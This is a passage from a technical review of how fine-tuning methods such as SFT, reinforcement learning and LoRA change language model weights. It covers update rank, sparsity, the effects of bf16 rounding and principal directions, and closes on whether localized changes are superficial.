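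The number of parameters that need training also depends on the task. Training 13 parameters raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average score to 50.1%, achieving about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. But on Minerva, a set of undergraduate problems from several sciences, the score rose only from 25.7% to 27.1%, while training 196 parameters raised it to 37.1% and full fine-tuning to 38.6%. This may be because such problems draw on more knowledge, although Minerva is only one benchmark.

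Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance. Llama barely improved on GSM8K with fewer than five trained parameters, and reached 85% with about 500. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. They also propose that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that training only changes its style, for example by making its answers longer. All their tests were in mathematics.

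They explain the advantage of reinforcement learning over SFT by how much the model has to learn under each method. When a program marks answers right or wrong, each answer provides at most one bit of useful information. With SFT, the model also has to learn the phrasing of every solution. This explanation fits the results but does not predict that as few as 13 parameters would be enough. The GSM8K training marked about 90,000 answers (7,500 problems, four answers each, three times over), so the limit is about 90,000 bits, while 13 parameters of 16 bits each hold only 208. The comparison also varies the source of the text along with the training method, as the Qwen Pilot Team's comparison of SFT and RLVR did.

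### Rank-one adapters for long reasoning

SFT can also work at rank one if it trains millions of parameters instead of a handful. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning examples from DeepSeek-R1. They limited the change to each of the seven matrices in every layer to rank one. The adapter had up to about 10 million trainable parameters, less than 0.03% of the model's parameter count.

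| Benchmark | Before training | Rank-one LoRA | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The last column compares gains over the starting model, not final scores. The fully fine-tuned model solved 11 more of AIME's 30 problems than the starting model did, and the model with the adapter solved 8 more.

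A rank-one change also makes the adapter easier to study, because its effect on each matrix's output depends on a single number at each token position. Ward and colleagues found that one of these numbers was consistently large on the word "Wait" and another on single-letter mathematical variables. Removing all the changes to MLP matrices severely lowered performance, while removing all the changes to attention matrices left the model better than before training.

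Low-rank training also works for small models. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used LoRA and reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Their best version solved 43.3% of the AIME 2024 problems, up from 23.3%. Training and testing it cost $9. The best of five models trained from the same starting point with full-parameter training also scored 43.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that LoRA quickly adapts the format of the reasoning while preserving the base model's knowledge. The scores alone are not enough to confirm this, because either a better format or better reasoning would raise them.

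### Where low-rank training falls short

The successes above mostly involve models that could already solve many of the problems. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) tested LoRA on Llama-2-7B, which was initially weak at both programming and mathematics. They compared instruction tuning on roughly 100 million tokens of questions and answers with continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of code or mathematical web pages. The table gives their best reported scores on HumanEval for programming and GSM8K for mathematics.

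| Training | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning, programming | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Instruction tuning, mathematics | 63.4% | 64.2% |
| Continued pretraining, programming | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Continued pretraining, mathematics | 20.3% | 29.3% |

Rank 256 is high for LoRA. Most studies use ranks of 8 to 64, and at those ranks LoRA did much worse in programming. After four passes through the instruction data, it scored 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64. In continued pretraining, even rank 256 fell short of full fine-tuning, and the gap widened with more data. LoRA needed 20 billion tokens of code to match what full fine-tuning achieved with 4 billion.

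The low-rank restriction also reduced forgetting. After instruction tuning on code, the fully tuned model averaged 41.4% on three tests of reasoning and common sense, while the model tuned with LoRA at rank 64 averaged 50.9%. But when the training was on mathematics, LoRA at rank 256 forgot nearly as much as full fine-tuning.

These results suggest that a low-rank change is enough when training mainly draws out or adjusts existing abilities, but is less adequate when the model must learn a lot of new material. On a general mix of instructions, LoRA matched full fine-tuning in chat quality even at lower ranks. Rank may not explain the whole gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning, because LoRA is also very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. But Biderman and colleagues searched for a good learning rate for each method, and performance on code rose steadily with rank, as one would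 expect if the low rank was limiting LoRA's performance.

### Measuring the rank of an unrestricted change

Because an unrestricted $\Delta W$ nearly always has full rank in the strict sense, researchers use softer measures. One is effective rank, which applies the entropy formula to the singular values:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i q_i \ln q_i\right), \qquad q_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

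The effective rank is 100 if 100 singular values are equal and 1 if all but one are zero. Other measures give the largest singular values more or less weight, and the choice of measure can change the result greatly. Suppose a 100 by 100 matrix has one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | Singular values at least 1% as large as the largest | 100 |
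| Effective rank | See the formula above | 88 |
| 90% energy rank | Strongest pieces needed to hold 90% of the squared Frobenius norm | 81 |
| Stable rank | Squared Frobenius norm divided by $\sigma_1^2$ | 2 |

This matrix has one strong direction, which holds half the squared norm, and a long tail of weak directions that hold the rest. A researcher could therefore describe it as full-rank or as having a rank of about two.

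Biderman and colleagues measured how many pieces of $\Delta W$ were needed to capture 90% of its squared norm in full fine-tuning. The number was 10 to 100 times the rank of typical LoRA settings, and it grew as training continued. The singular values of the whole matrix $W$ hardly changed, even though $\Delta W$ had a high rank. Full fine-tuning therefore did not produce a low-rank change on these tasks, including instruction tuning in mathematics, where LoRA at rank 64 had come within two points of full fine-tuning.

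LoRA and full fine-tuning can also change the weights differently. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2025), Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues compared the singular vectors of $W$ before and after training. According to Altaf's summary, LoRA introduced new dominant directions that full fine-tuning did not. Similar scores from the two methods are therefore poor evidence that they changed the weights in the same way.

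### The leading component of RLVR updates

For reinforcement learning, there is stronger evidence that a single direction matters, even when training is unrestricted. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) fully trained a range of models and then rebuilt each from a small part of its update.

1. Compute the SVD of each $\Delta W$.
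2. Keep only the leading component, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$.
3. Multiply it by a constant so that its norm equals that of the whole $\Delta W$.
4. Add the result to the base model.

On average, these rank-one models had a relative accuracy of 99.17%, meaning their accuracy on reasoning tasks divided by that of the trained models. Cai and colleagues describe this as over 99% of the gains, but the ratio includes accuracy the models had before training. Like the grafting figures of Panigrahi and colleagues, it can therefore overstate the recovery. For example, Qwen3-8B scored 78.5% on GSM8K after 5% of its training and 94.4% at the end, so the early checkpoint would already have a relative accuracy of 83%. The problem is smaller on AIME 2024, where the same checkpoints scored 7.5% and 28.5%, a relative accuracy of 26%.

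The third step, rescaling, also matters. If the leading component holds 4% of the squared norm, it has to be made five times as large to match the norm of $\Delta W$. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, note that without this rescaling the component would be too small to have an effect. Cai and colleagues got the best results at about 0.7 times the full rescaling, which in this example would still be 3.5 times the original size. A large enough move along the leading direction therefore produces most of the gain, but training itself moved much less in that direction. Other components with large singular values also improved reasoning when Cai and colleagues tested them alone, though less than the leading one.

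An update can have one especially useful direction and still be spread over many others, which resolves an apparent disagreement between the two studies. Cai and colleagues call RLVR updates approximately low-rank, while Ye and colleagues find that the updates' effective rank "remains substantial" and that the leading component does not hold most of the squared norm.

The same procedure worked poorly for SFT and distillation, which needed many more components to recover their gains. Yet Ward and colleagues obtained most of the benefit of SFT on reasoning examples by restricting the weight change to rank one from the start of training. Unrestricted SFT apparently spreads its change over many directions even where a rank-one change would give most of the benefit.

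Ye and colleagues try to explain the leading component by noting that the gradient from a single token is a column times a row, and so has rank one. But the sum of many rank-one matrices can have any rank. SFT gradients also have this form, so the argument cannot explain why the two methods differ.

Cai and colleagues found that the leading component also changes in a nearly straight line during training, so they could predict its later values from early checkpoints. For Qwen3-8B, the average score on six benchmarks was 46.3% after 40% of training. Extrapolating the component from that point raised it to 53.3%, compared with 53.4% for the fully trained model.

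### What the rest of an RLVR update does

If the leading component supplies the reasoning gain, the other components might be noise. Ye and colleagues tested this by keeping only the rescaled leading component of the weight change in several trained models and measuring abilities outside mathematics. The table gives the scores before and after this step.

| Model | Following instructions | General knowledge (MMLU) | Safety |
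|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-R1 | 78.2% to 74.6% | 74.3% to 71.2% | 77.4% to 73.2% |
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 38.7% to 31.6% | 78.0% to 74.8% | 82.3% to 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-DAPO | 53.4% to 46.7% | 86.5% to 83.4% | 86.6% to 82.2% |

They conclude that the other components preserve a model's general abilities. However, the rescaled leading component may also damage those abilities. The rank-one version of Qwen2.5-7B-R1 scored below both the trained model and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which appears to be the trained model's starting point and scored 78.7%, 74.6% and 78.3% on these tests. Removing something that RLVR had taught would at worst return the model to its earlier scores, so the lower scores suggest that the enlarged component disturbs other abilities. The full update may avoid this because the smaller components offset the disturbance, or because the leading component is harmless at its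 original size. Testing the leading component at several sizes on these benchmarks would help to distinguish these two explanations.

In another experiment, Ye and colleagues trained one model on a number puzzle and another on GSM8K, reducing each model's update to its leading component after every ten steps. This lowered the rewards on the training problems, but accuracy on new problems was only slightly worse than with ordinary training. They infer that much of the discarded part of the update fits the training problems without improving reasoning more generally.

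### Comparing an update with noise

Altaf argues that the rank and effective rank of a weight change mean little unless they are compared with the same measures on a random matrix of the same shape. Without that comparison, a rank of 97% of the maximum seems to indicate a change with no structure, and an effective rank of 82% seems to indicate one only a little more concentrated. The table shows averages for Qwen2.5-0.5B, as percentages of the maximum possible rank.

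| Matrix | Threshold count | Effective rank | 90% energy rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random matrix | 99.6% | 92.8% | 71.6% | 43.6% |
| Pretrained weights | 97.6% | 84.6% | 59.0% | 17.8% |
| Change from SFT | 97.3% | 81.6% | 54.1% | 9.7% |
| Change from training on Wikipedia | 97.2% | 81.0% | 53.1% | 9.3% |
| Change from training on scrambled text | 94.1% | 74.5% | 44.0% | 4.2% |

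The weight change from SFT is high-rank but far from random. Its threshold count is close to that of a random matrix, but by stable rank it is 4.5 times more concentrated. Its strongest component holds 4.2% of the squared norm, compared with 0.6% for a random matrix, and most of the rest is spread over a long tail of weaker components. Altaf found the same pattern in 13 pairs of released models with up to 8 billion parameters.

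Even the stable rank, at 9.7% of the maximum, is not low by LoRA's standards. Most matrices in this model have a maximum rank of 896, so 9.7% is about 87.

The table also shows that weight changes can be concentrated without alignment tuning. Training on Wikipedia gave nearly the same values as SFT on instructions, and training on text with its words in random order gave the most concentrated change. Altaf could not explain the random-order result.

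Similarly, in preference tuning, almost none of the update's measured structure came from learning the preferences. Altaf trained one model by DPO on real preferences and another on the same data with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half of the pairs. On new pairs, the first model favoured the better answer 65% of the time and the second 51%, close to chance. Yet the stable ranks of their updates were 5.3% and 5.5%, and the strongest directions of the two updates overlapped about as much as those of two runs on real preferences.

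These controlled runs used models of at most 0.5 billion parameters, and the DPO comparison used only one model. Altaf's study is a single-author preprint. Larger models with longer training might show a clearer difference between kinds of data.

Rounding can inflate the apparent rank as well. Developers usually release weights in a 16-bit format called bf16, and rounding to it adds a little noise to each matrix. In OLMo 2 1B, the changes from DPO and from reinforcement learning were each under half a percent of the size of the weights. Only 13% and 3% of their singular values, respectively, were larger than rounding alone could produce. Altaf cites reports that such updates reach more than 99% of full rank, but rounding may account for much of that rank when the updates are this small.

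This also makes the tail of an RLVR update harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues argue that its singular values fall too steadily to be random, but those of a random square matrix also fall steadily, so this is weak evidence of structure. Comparing the tail with noise and rounding error would be a better test.

Altaf applied the same reasoning to *Timber* (2025), in which Wu, Yang and colleagues found that post-training barely changed the effective rank of $W$ and took this as evidence that post-training is superficial. In Qwen3-0.6B, post-training changed that rank by 0.13% and raised GSM8K accuracy from 59.5% to 64.5%. A random update of the same size also changed the rank by only about 0.5%, but it cut accuracy to between 4% and 5%.

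Altaf then built another update with the same singular values as the real one but random directions. The two updates have the same rank by every measure, but accuracy fell to 5.8% with the random directions.

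## Are the weight changes sparse, and which directions do they take?

The rank of a weight change doesn't determine how many weights changed, so fine-tuning could make a high-rank change to a matrix by changing only a few of its weights. For example, adding 1 to each diagonal entry of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix changes only 0.1% of the entries, but the change has rank 1,000, the highest possible. Adding 1 to every entry is a change of rank one.

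### Counting the weights that changed

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported this combination for reinforcement learning, a term they use for DPO and similar preference methods as well as RLVR. They compared public models from before and after a stage of training and measured update sparsity, the share of weights left unchanged, meaning that they moved by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96.0% of the weights unchanged in the ten models of their main comparison, while SFT left only 6 to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which had more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no SFT, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged.

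Nearly every matrix in every layer had a similar share of changed weights, except that the normalization weights hardly changed. The weight changes had 99.2 to 99.8% of the maximum rank. Sparse changes can have such high rank when they are scattered. If a fifth of the entries in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix change at scattered positions, each row has about 800 changed entries, and there is no reason for one row to be a linear combination of the others.

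Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether training only the changed weights, which they call a subnetwork, would be enough.

1. Train all the weights, and record which ones differ from the starting model at the end.
2. Return to the starting model and repeat the training with the same data and settings, but freeze every other weight.
3. Compare the two trained models.

Training only the subnetwork gave slightly better scores than training all the weights, at 41.9% against 40.3% with DPO and 72.2% against 69.8% with PRIME. PRIME is a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards intermediate steps. The two resulting models had matching values for 94.0% of their weights with DPO and 90.5% with PRIME. With a looser tolerance of 0.0001, all the weights matched.

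The scores are good evidence that these weights can hold the new behaviour, but the agreement figures are less impressive than they look because the frozen weights match almost by definition. If the DPO run left about 81% of weights unchanged, as in a public model with similar training, the 6% of weights that disagree are all among the 19% that were trained, so about a third of the trained weights ended at different values. Agreement at the looser tolerance may mean only that few weights moved by more than 0.0001. The test also uses a subnetwork identified from a completed run and includes no random subnetwork of the same size for comparison.

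Different runs changed many of the same weights. In two runs with different random seeds, about 60% of the weights that changed in one also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the pretrained model contains a partly reusable subnetwork.

Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run barely changed the sparsity (69.8% with it, 68.8% without). The training text seemed to matter much more. SFT of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct solutions left about 91% of weights unchanged, while DPO on text unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that sparsity comes mainly from training on text the model would already write. But many of these figures come from public models, which can differ in learning rate and training length as well as data.

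### How rounding hides small changes

All the models in that study store their weights in bf16 (bfloat16), which can represent only 128 evenly spaced steps between each power of two and the next. For a weight near 0.02, which lies between 1/64 and 1/32, each step is about 0.00012. If training moves this weight by less than half a step, about 0.00006, rounding returns it to its old value. Near 0.001, each step is only 0.0000076, so a change of 0.00001 would alter the stored weight there, though it would be rounded away at 0.02.

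Training software usually keeps a more precise 32-bit master copy of the weights and rounds it to bf16 for the model's computations. Small changes can add up in the master copy until the rounded value changes. With the Adam family of optimizers and a learning rate of 0.000001, a typical step moves a weight by at most about the learning rate. A weight near 0.02 then needs about 60 steps in the same direction before its bf16 value changes, or thousands if the steps go up and down at random.

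A fixed tolerance of 0.00001 adds a different error, because a weight near 0.001 can move to the next bf16 value and still count as unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated their count with a much stricter tolerance. Sparsity fell from 96.0% to 71.8% for one model trained with KTO, a preference method, and from 80.8% to 52.5% for a model trained with PPO. It barely changed for DeepSeekMath-7B, trained with GRPO, falling from 68.5% to 68.1%.

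In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed tolerance with one that scales with each weight, so that a weight counts as unchanged only if its stored bf16 value stays the same.

| Starting model | Training | Unchanged weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B base | SFT | 0.6% |
| The resulting SFT model | GRPO | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-14B base | SFT | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B base | GRPO | 68.3% |
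| Qwen3-30B | GRPO | 91.7% |
| Distilled DeepSeek-R1, 1.5B | GRPO, long mixed training | 38.4% |

Across all the models tested, SFT left 0.6 to 18.8% of the weights unchanged and RLVR left 36 to 92%. RLVR therefore still changes fewer weights than SFT under a more careful count, though it can change nearly two thirds of them.

### The same updates in 32 bits

Zhu and colleagues argue that most of the "unchanged" weights did change, but by too little to show up after rounding. When they raised the learning rate so that more of the changes would exceed the rounding threshold, the sparsity largely disappeared. They also cite an experiment by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the sparsity mostly disappeared with 32-bit storage.

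Two papers from 2026 measured how many weights change in a single update. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same. Sparse gradients therefore cannot explain why so few values changed. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) directly compared number formats while training Qwen3-30B with GRPO. The table gives the share of weights that changed between consecutive transfers of weights to the copy of the model that generates text.

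| Number format | Weights that changed |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| FP16 (16 bits, finer steps than bf16) | 2.43% |
| bf16 | 0.61% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 0.07% |

Four other training set-ups gave similar results for the 32-bit and bf16 formats. These shares describe a single update, so they aren't comparable with the 36 to 92% above, which describes whole training runs. But they show that the same update can be almost completely dense or sparse, depending on the format.

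The part of an update that bf16 rounding hides can also have large effects. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, trained Qwen3 models of up to 4 billion parameters and tested both the 32-bit master weights and the bf16 copy. On 64 logic puzzles, a single training step raised the master's accuracy from 17% to 84%, while the bf16 copy stayed at 19% over three steps. In a programming run, the bf16 copy later scored 59.8% and the master only 9.1%, apparently because the master had accumulated small changes that were never tested, since the bf16 copy generated the text. Of nine runs with ordinary rounding, five had a gap of at least 12 points at some checkpoint, and two had one at the end.

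Gao and Gao also changed the rounding rule. Under stochastic rounding, a value a quarter of the way from one bf16 number up to the next is rounded up a quarter of the time, so small changes have an effect on average. The share of stored weights that changed at each step rose from about 0.5% to between 2 and 15%. When they trained on the copy rounded in this way, the final score was more than a point higher in 18 of 25 matched comparisons, within a point in six and lower in one. Several of the set-ups had only one seed, but nothing in the results suggests that reinforcement learning needs sparse updates to work.

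### What remains of the sparsity claim

In bf16, models trained by reinforcement learning differ from their starting points in far fewer weights than SFT models do. Miahi and Belilovsky took advantage of this by sending only the changed values from the training machines to the machines generating text, which cut the traffic more than 100-fold without altering the weights that arrived.

The evidence that only a small subnetwork does the learning is much weaker. Sparsity in bf16 mostly indicates that weights moved little relative to their size. Miahi and Belilovsky point out that reinforcement learning typically uses lower learning rates than SFT because it becomes unstable at higher ones. Their GRPO runs became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005. Part of the contrast between SFT and reinforcement learning may therefore come from the learning rate. The sparse result for SFT on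 a model's own solutions suggests that the training text matters too, but separating the two effects would require runs with the same learning rate and number of steps.

Rounding could also explain some of the overlap between runs. A small weight needs a smaller update to reach the next bf16 value, and Zhu and colleagues found that the changed positions included more small weights than expected by chance. Two runs that updated every weight at random would therefore still appear to change many of the same weights.

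### When the storage format decides which layers change

Rounding can also hide changes from other kinds of fine-tuning. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) trained a LoRA adapter for Nemotron-3.5, a 120-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, on a stronger model's successful examples of software engineering. They then added the adapter to two versions of Nemotron-3.5, one with weights stored in bf16 and one with a mix of 8-bit and 4-bit formats, which takes fewer computing resources to run. The table shows how much of the adapter's norm remained after rounding.

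| Part of the model | bf16 version | Mixed 8-bit and 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 34% | 12% (8-bit) |
| Input matrices of the Mamba layers | 32% | 8% (8-bit) |
| Shared experts (MLP blocks that every token uses) | 37% | 0% (4-bit) |
| All adapted parts | 34% | 7% |

In bf16, every part kept about a third of its update. In the mixed version, the storage format determined which parts changed. The shared experts had received a larger update than the attention matrices, but none of their 4-bit values changed. If you compared this version with its base, fine-tuning would seem not to have updated the shared experts.

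Rounding to bf16 also changed the structure of the update. The adapter's update was low-rank and touched nearly every entry of its matrices, but only 2.6% of the entries changed enough to survive rounding, which left a sparse update. Its cosine similarity with the trained update was about 0.26, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Rounding away scattered entries also generally destroys low rank.

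To deal with this, Sandha and colleagues rounded the weights at every training step and computed the loss on the rounded weights, so that training optimized the part of the update that would survive rounding. The resulting bf16 model scored 69.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 60.7% for the original. After rounding, an ordinary adapter trained with the same data and objective kept the same share of its norm but lost most of its benchmark gain. These results come from Abacus.AI, which released the models.

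### Principal directions of the base weights

Counting changed entries doesn't show how a change affects a matrix's output. To study this effect, researchers often apply the SVD to the base weights $W$ instead of to $\Delta W$. The principal directions of $W$ are the input directions $v_i$ and output directions $u_i$ with the largest singular values, along which the pretrained matrix acts most strongly. These differ from the leading component of an RLVR update, which is the strongest direction of $\Delta W$.

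A small example shows what an update can do to them.

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_A = \begin{pmatrix} 10.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_B = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both updates have a norm of 0.5. The first raises the largest singular value from 10 to 10.5 and leaves all the directions unchanged. The second raises it only to 10.01 but turns the main input direction by about 3 degrees. It also changes the output for the input $(0, 1)$ from $(0, 1)$ to $(0.5, 1)$. A matrix can therefore keep nearly the same singular values and still behave differently.

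Zhu and colleagues found that RLVR left the singular values almost identical to those of the base model and rotated the principal directions only slightly, while SFT changed both much more. This was true in Qwen3-8B, where RLVR followed SFT, and in Qwen3-14B, where the two methods started from the same base model and reached similar mathematics scores. Preference tuning by DPO and reinforcement learning for tool-using agents also left the principal directions nearly unchanged.

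They also looked at individual entries by rebuilding each matrix from its largest SVD components and calling the largest entries of the result "principal weights". RLVR changed fewer of these than expected by chance. This is weaker evidence than the rotation measurements, because principal weights tend to be large, and a large weight needs a bigger update before its stored bf16 value changes.

### The proposed mechanism

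Zhu and colleagues explain these findings with what they call the Three-Gate Theory.

1. Each step of reinforcement learning reweights the model's own answers, so its predictions stay close to those before the step. Under certain assumptions, this limits the size of the weight change.
2. The structure of the pretrained weights steers the limited change away from principal directions, where a small movement would alter the model's behaviour a lot.
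3. Rounding to bf16 hides the smallest movements, which makes the update look sparse.

For the second step, they use a theorem from matrix theory. If $\theta$ is the angle by which the top $k$ directions turn, then

$$\sin\theta \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}}$$

where $\|\Delta W\|_2$ is the largest singular value of the update. In the example, the limit for the top direction is $0.5/9 \approx 0.056$, or 3.2 degrees, and the second update came close to it.

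This limit depends only on the size of the update, so it applies equally to a small SFT update or to random noise. It explains why small updates rotate the principal directions little, but not why RLVR updates would avoid those directions. RLVR updates are often smaller than SFT updates, which could by itself explain some of the difference in rotation. Rescaling both updates to the same norm before measuring the angles would better test whether they differ in direction.

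To test whether the pretrained structure guides the update, Zhu and colleagues rotated the weights inside the attention heads of two layers without changing the model's output. They also reordered the heads in one of the two. After training, the weight positions that had changed in these layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run no more than chance would predict, while the overlap in untouched layers was still above chance. They regard this as strong causal evidence that the pretrained structure does guide the update. But the rotation also changes which weights are large and which are small, so rounding could produce the same result. Comparing the 32-bit changes would help distinguish the two explanations.

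In a more direct test, only some of the weights in the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model were trained. These weights were chosen before training began, and accuracy was averaged over four mathematics tests.

| Weights trained | Share of weights | Accuracy after 320 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% |
| Small weights | 59% | 56.7% |
| Small or non-principal weights | 74% | 56.2% |
| Random selection | 74% | 55.3% |
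| Non-principal weights | 50% | 55.4% |
| Principal weights | 50% | 53.8% |

Training only the principal weights worked worst, as the theory predicts, and still did after 500 steps. But the differences were modest. Training a random selection of weights came within about two points of training all of them, so the success of a chosen subnetwork is limited evidence that its weights are special.

The theory also predicts that PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts from the principal directions, will suit reinforcement learning poorly. In these experiments, it had no clear advantage over ordinary LoRA and often collapsed earlier at high learning rates. The principal directions can still be useful for reinforcement learning, though. Morris and colleagues' TinyLoRA, which can recombine only the two strongest directions of each matrix, recovered most of the gain from full training in one Qwen model.

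### Which part of an update carries the gain

Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, tested different parts of an update separately. They studied 12 series of models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, each with one or more stages of SFT or reinforcement learning. They express each update in the base matrix's own directions:

$$P = U_0^{\top}\, \Delta W\, V_0$$

where the columns of $U_0$ and $V_0$ are the $u_i$ and $v_i$ of the base weights. The diagonal entries of $P$ strengthen or weaken existing pieces, like the first update in the example. The off-diagonal entries connect an existing input direction to a different output direction, like the second. If the matrix isn't square, a third part of the update can lie outside the base matrix's directions altogether.

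The singular values hardly changed in any of the models. Qi, Tang and Zhu found that the cosine similarity between the lists of singular values before and after each stage was always above 0.9999. This measure is not very sensitive, though. Changing singular values of 10, 5 and 1 to 10.1, 5 and 1 gives a similarity of 0.99999, and doubling all of them gives exactly 1.

In a more informative experiment, Qi, Tang and Zhu removed the diagonal part of each update and tested the models on five mathematics benchmarks. In 24 of the 25 cases where training had helped, the score stayed within 4.3 points of the fully trained model's, so the gains rarely depended on making existing pieces stronger or weaker. However, the diagonal holds only 4,096 of the 16.8 million entries of $P$ for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, so removing it usually discards very little of the update.

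The exception was a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by SFT on outputs from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Without the diagonal part, its score fell by 20.3 points. Its responses repeatedly went back over earlier reasoning without giving an answer, and used the word "Wait" 172 times on average, up from 46.

Their results only partly agree with *The Path Not Taken*. SFT often produced larger updates than reinforcement learning, and larger updates could have more of their norm on the diagonal. But the size of the diagonal part did not cleanly separate the two methods. Some of the apparent difference between SFT and RLVR may therefore come from how far each moved the weights.

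Qi, Tang and Zhu also compared the directions of successive updates. When reinforcement learning followed SFT, the off-diagonal parts of the two updates were nearly orthogonal, so the second stage neither continued the first nor undid it. Unrelated updates would also be nearly orthogonal, because two random updates to a matrix of this size typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.0002. When SFT and reinforcement learning started separately from the same base model, their updates were weakly aligned, which suggests the two methods had at least a little in common.

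## Does a localized change mean a shallow one?

Findings that fine-tuning changes few tokens, few directions or few stored weights often lead to an argument like this:

1. Fine-tuning changes the model in few places, or by a small amount.
2. The processing that the model learned in pretraining is therefore mostly intact.
3. The new behaviour is therefore superficial, meaning that it is easy to remove and narrow in its effects.

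Whether a change counts as localized depends on the measure, since the same update can be sparse in bf16 and dense in 32 bits. Even when a change is localized, each conclusion drawn from that needs its own evidence. Experiments on small models show that fine-tuning often leaves old abilities in place. But a change that mostly reuses old abilities can still affect the model's answers on many topics, and some attempts to remove such a change by editing the weights have failed.

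### Old abilities under a new layer

Nobody has a full list of what a large language model learned in pretraining, so it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning deleted an ability or only hid it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, avoided this problem by training small transformers on artificial strings of letters. One task was to count how often a letter occurs. In one version, they pretrained the models almost entirely on counting a's, then fine-tuned them only on counting b's.

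The researchers also built a shortcut into some of the fine-tuning data, where every string had exactly one more b than it had a's. A model could give the right answer for these strings by counting the a's as before and adding one. The researchers call a small addition to an existing ability like this a "wrapper". They looked for it in several ways.

- They searched for neurons whose removal would restore the old task. When fine-tuning had used a low learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons brought back the ability to count a's and damaged the ability to count b's.
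- They trained linear probes on the activations. In most cases, a probe could still read off the number of a's after fine-tuning.
- They examined attention in a second kind of model, made by compiling a hand-written counting program into transformer weights. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, this model still attended to the a's.
- They retrained the fine-tuned models on the old task and measured how quickly the ability returned.

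These results support the view that fine-tuning leaves old processing intact, but the learning rate mattered a lot. At a rate ten times higher, which was still a tenth of the pretraining rate, the probes recovered less information about the a's in models that had seen few b's in pretraining. Attention in the compiled model also moved away from the a's when the data contained no shortcut. The wrapper is therefore one possible outcome of fine-tuning, more likely when updates are small and an old ability almost solves the new task.

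The retraining results are also weaker in the most important case, where pretraining had included very few questions about b's and the model relied on the shortcut. The ability to count a's then took about 3,000 steps to return, compared with 100 to 1,000 when pretraining had included many such questions. A comparison model that had learned to count b's from the start needed about 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and learned only at the higher learning rate. The fine-tuned model's old ability therefore saved it only about a third of the steps.

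Jain and colleagues repeated the retraining test with small models that write simple English stories. They fine-tuned these models to stop including plot twists, then trained them to include twists again. The control model had not been trained on any stories with twists before the test. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the control and one of the six fine-tuned versions.

| Steps of retraining | 0 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
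|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to avoid twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Never saw twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

This version gives a fair comparison because it started at the same rate as the control. Four of the others still put twists in 31 to 69% of their stories before any retraining, so fine-tuning had not removed the behaviour. The fine-tuned model relearned twists faster at first, which suggests it had kept some of the ability, but the advantage was gone by 3,000 steps.

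### A small change spread through the network

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found a similar result with ordinary text and a standard training method. They used DPO to make GPT2-medium, a small language model with 24 layers, produce less toxic text. To see what changed, they wrote the output of each MLP step as a sum over its neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

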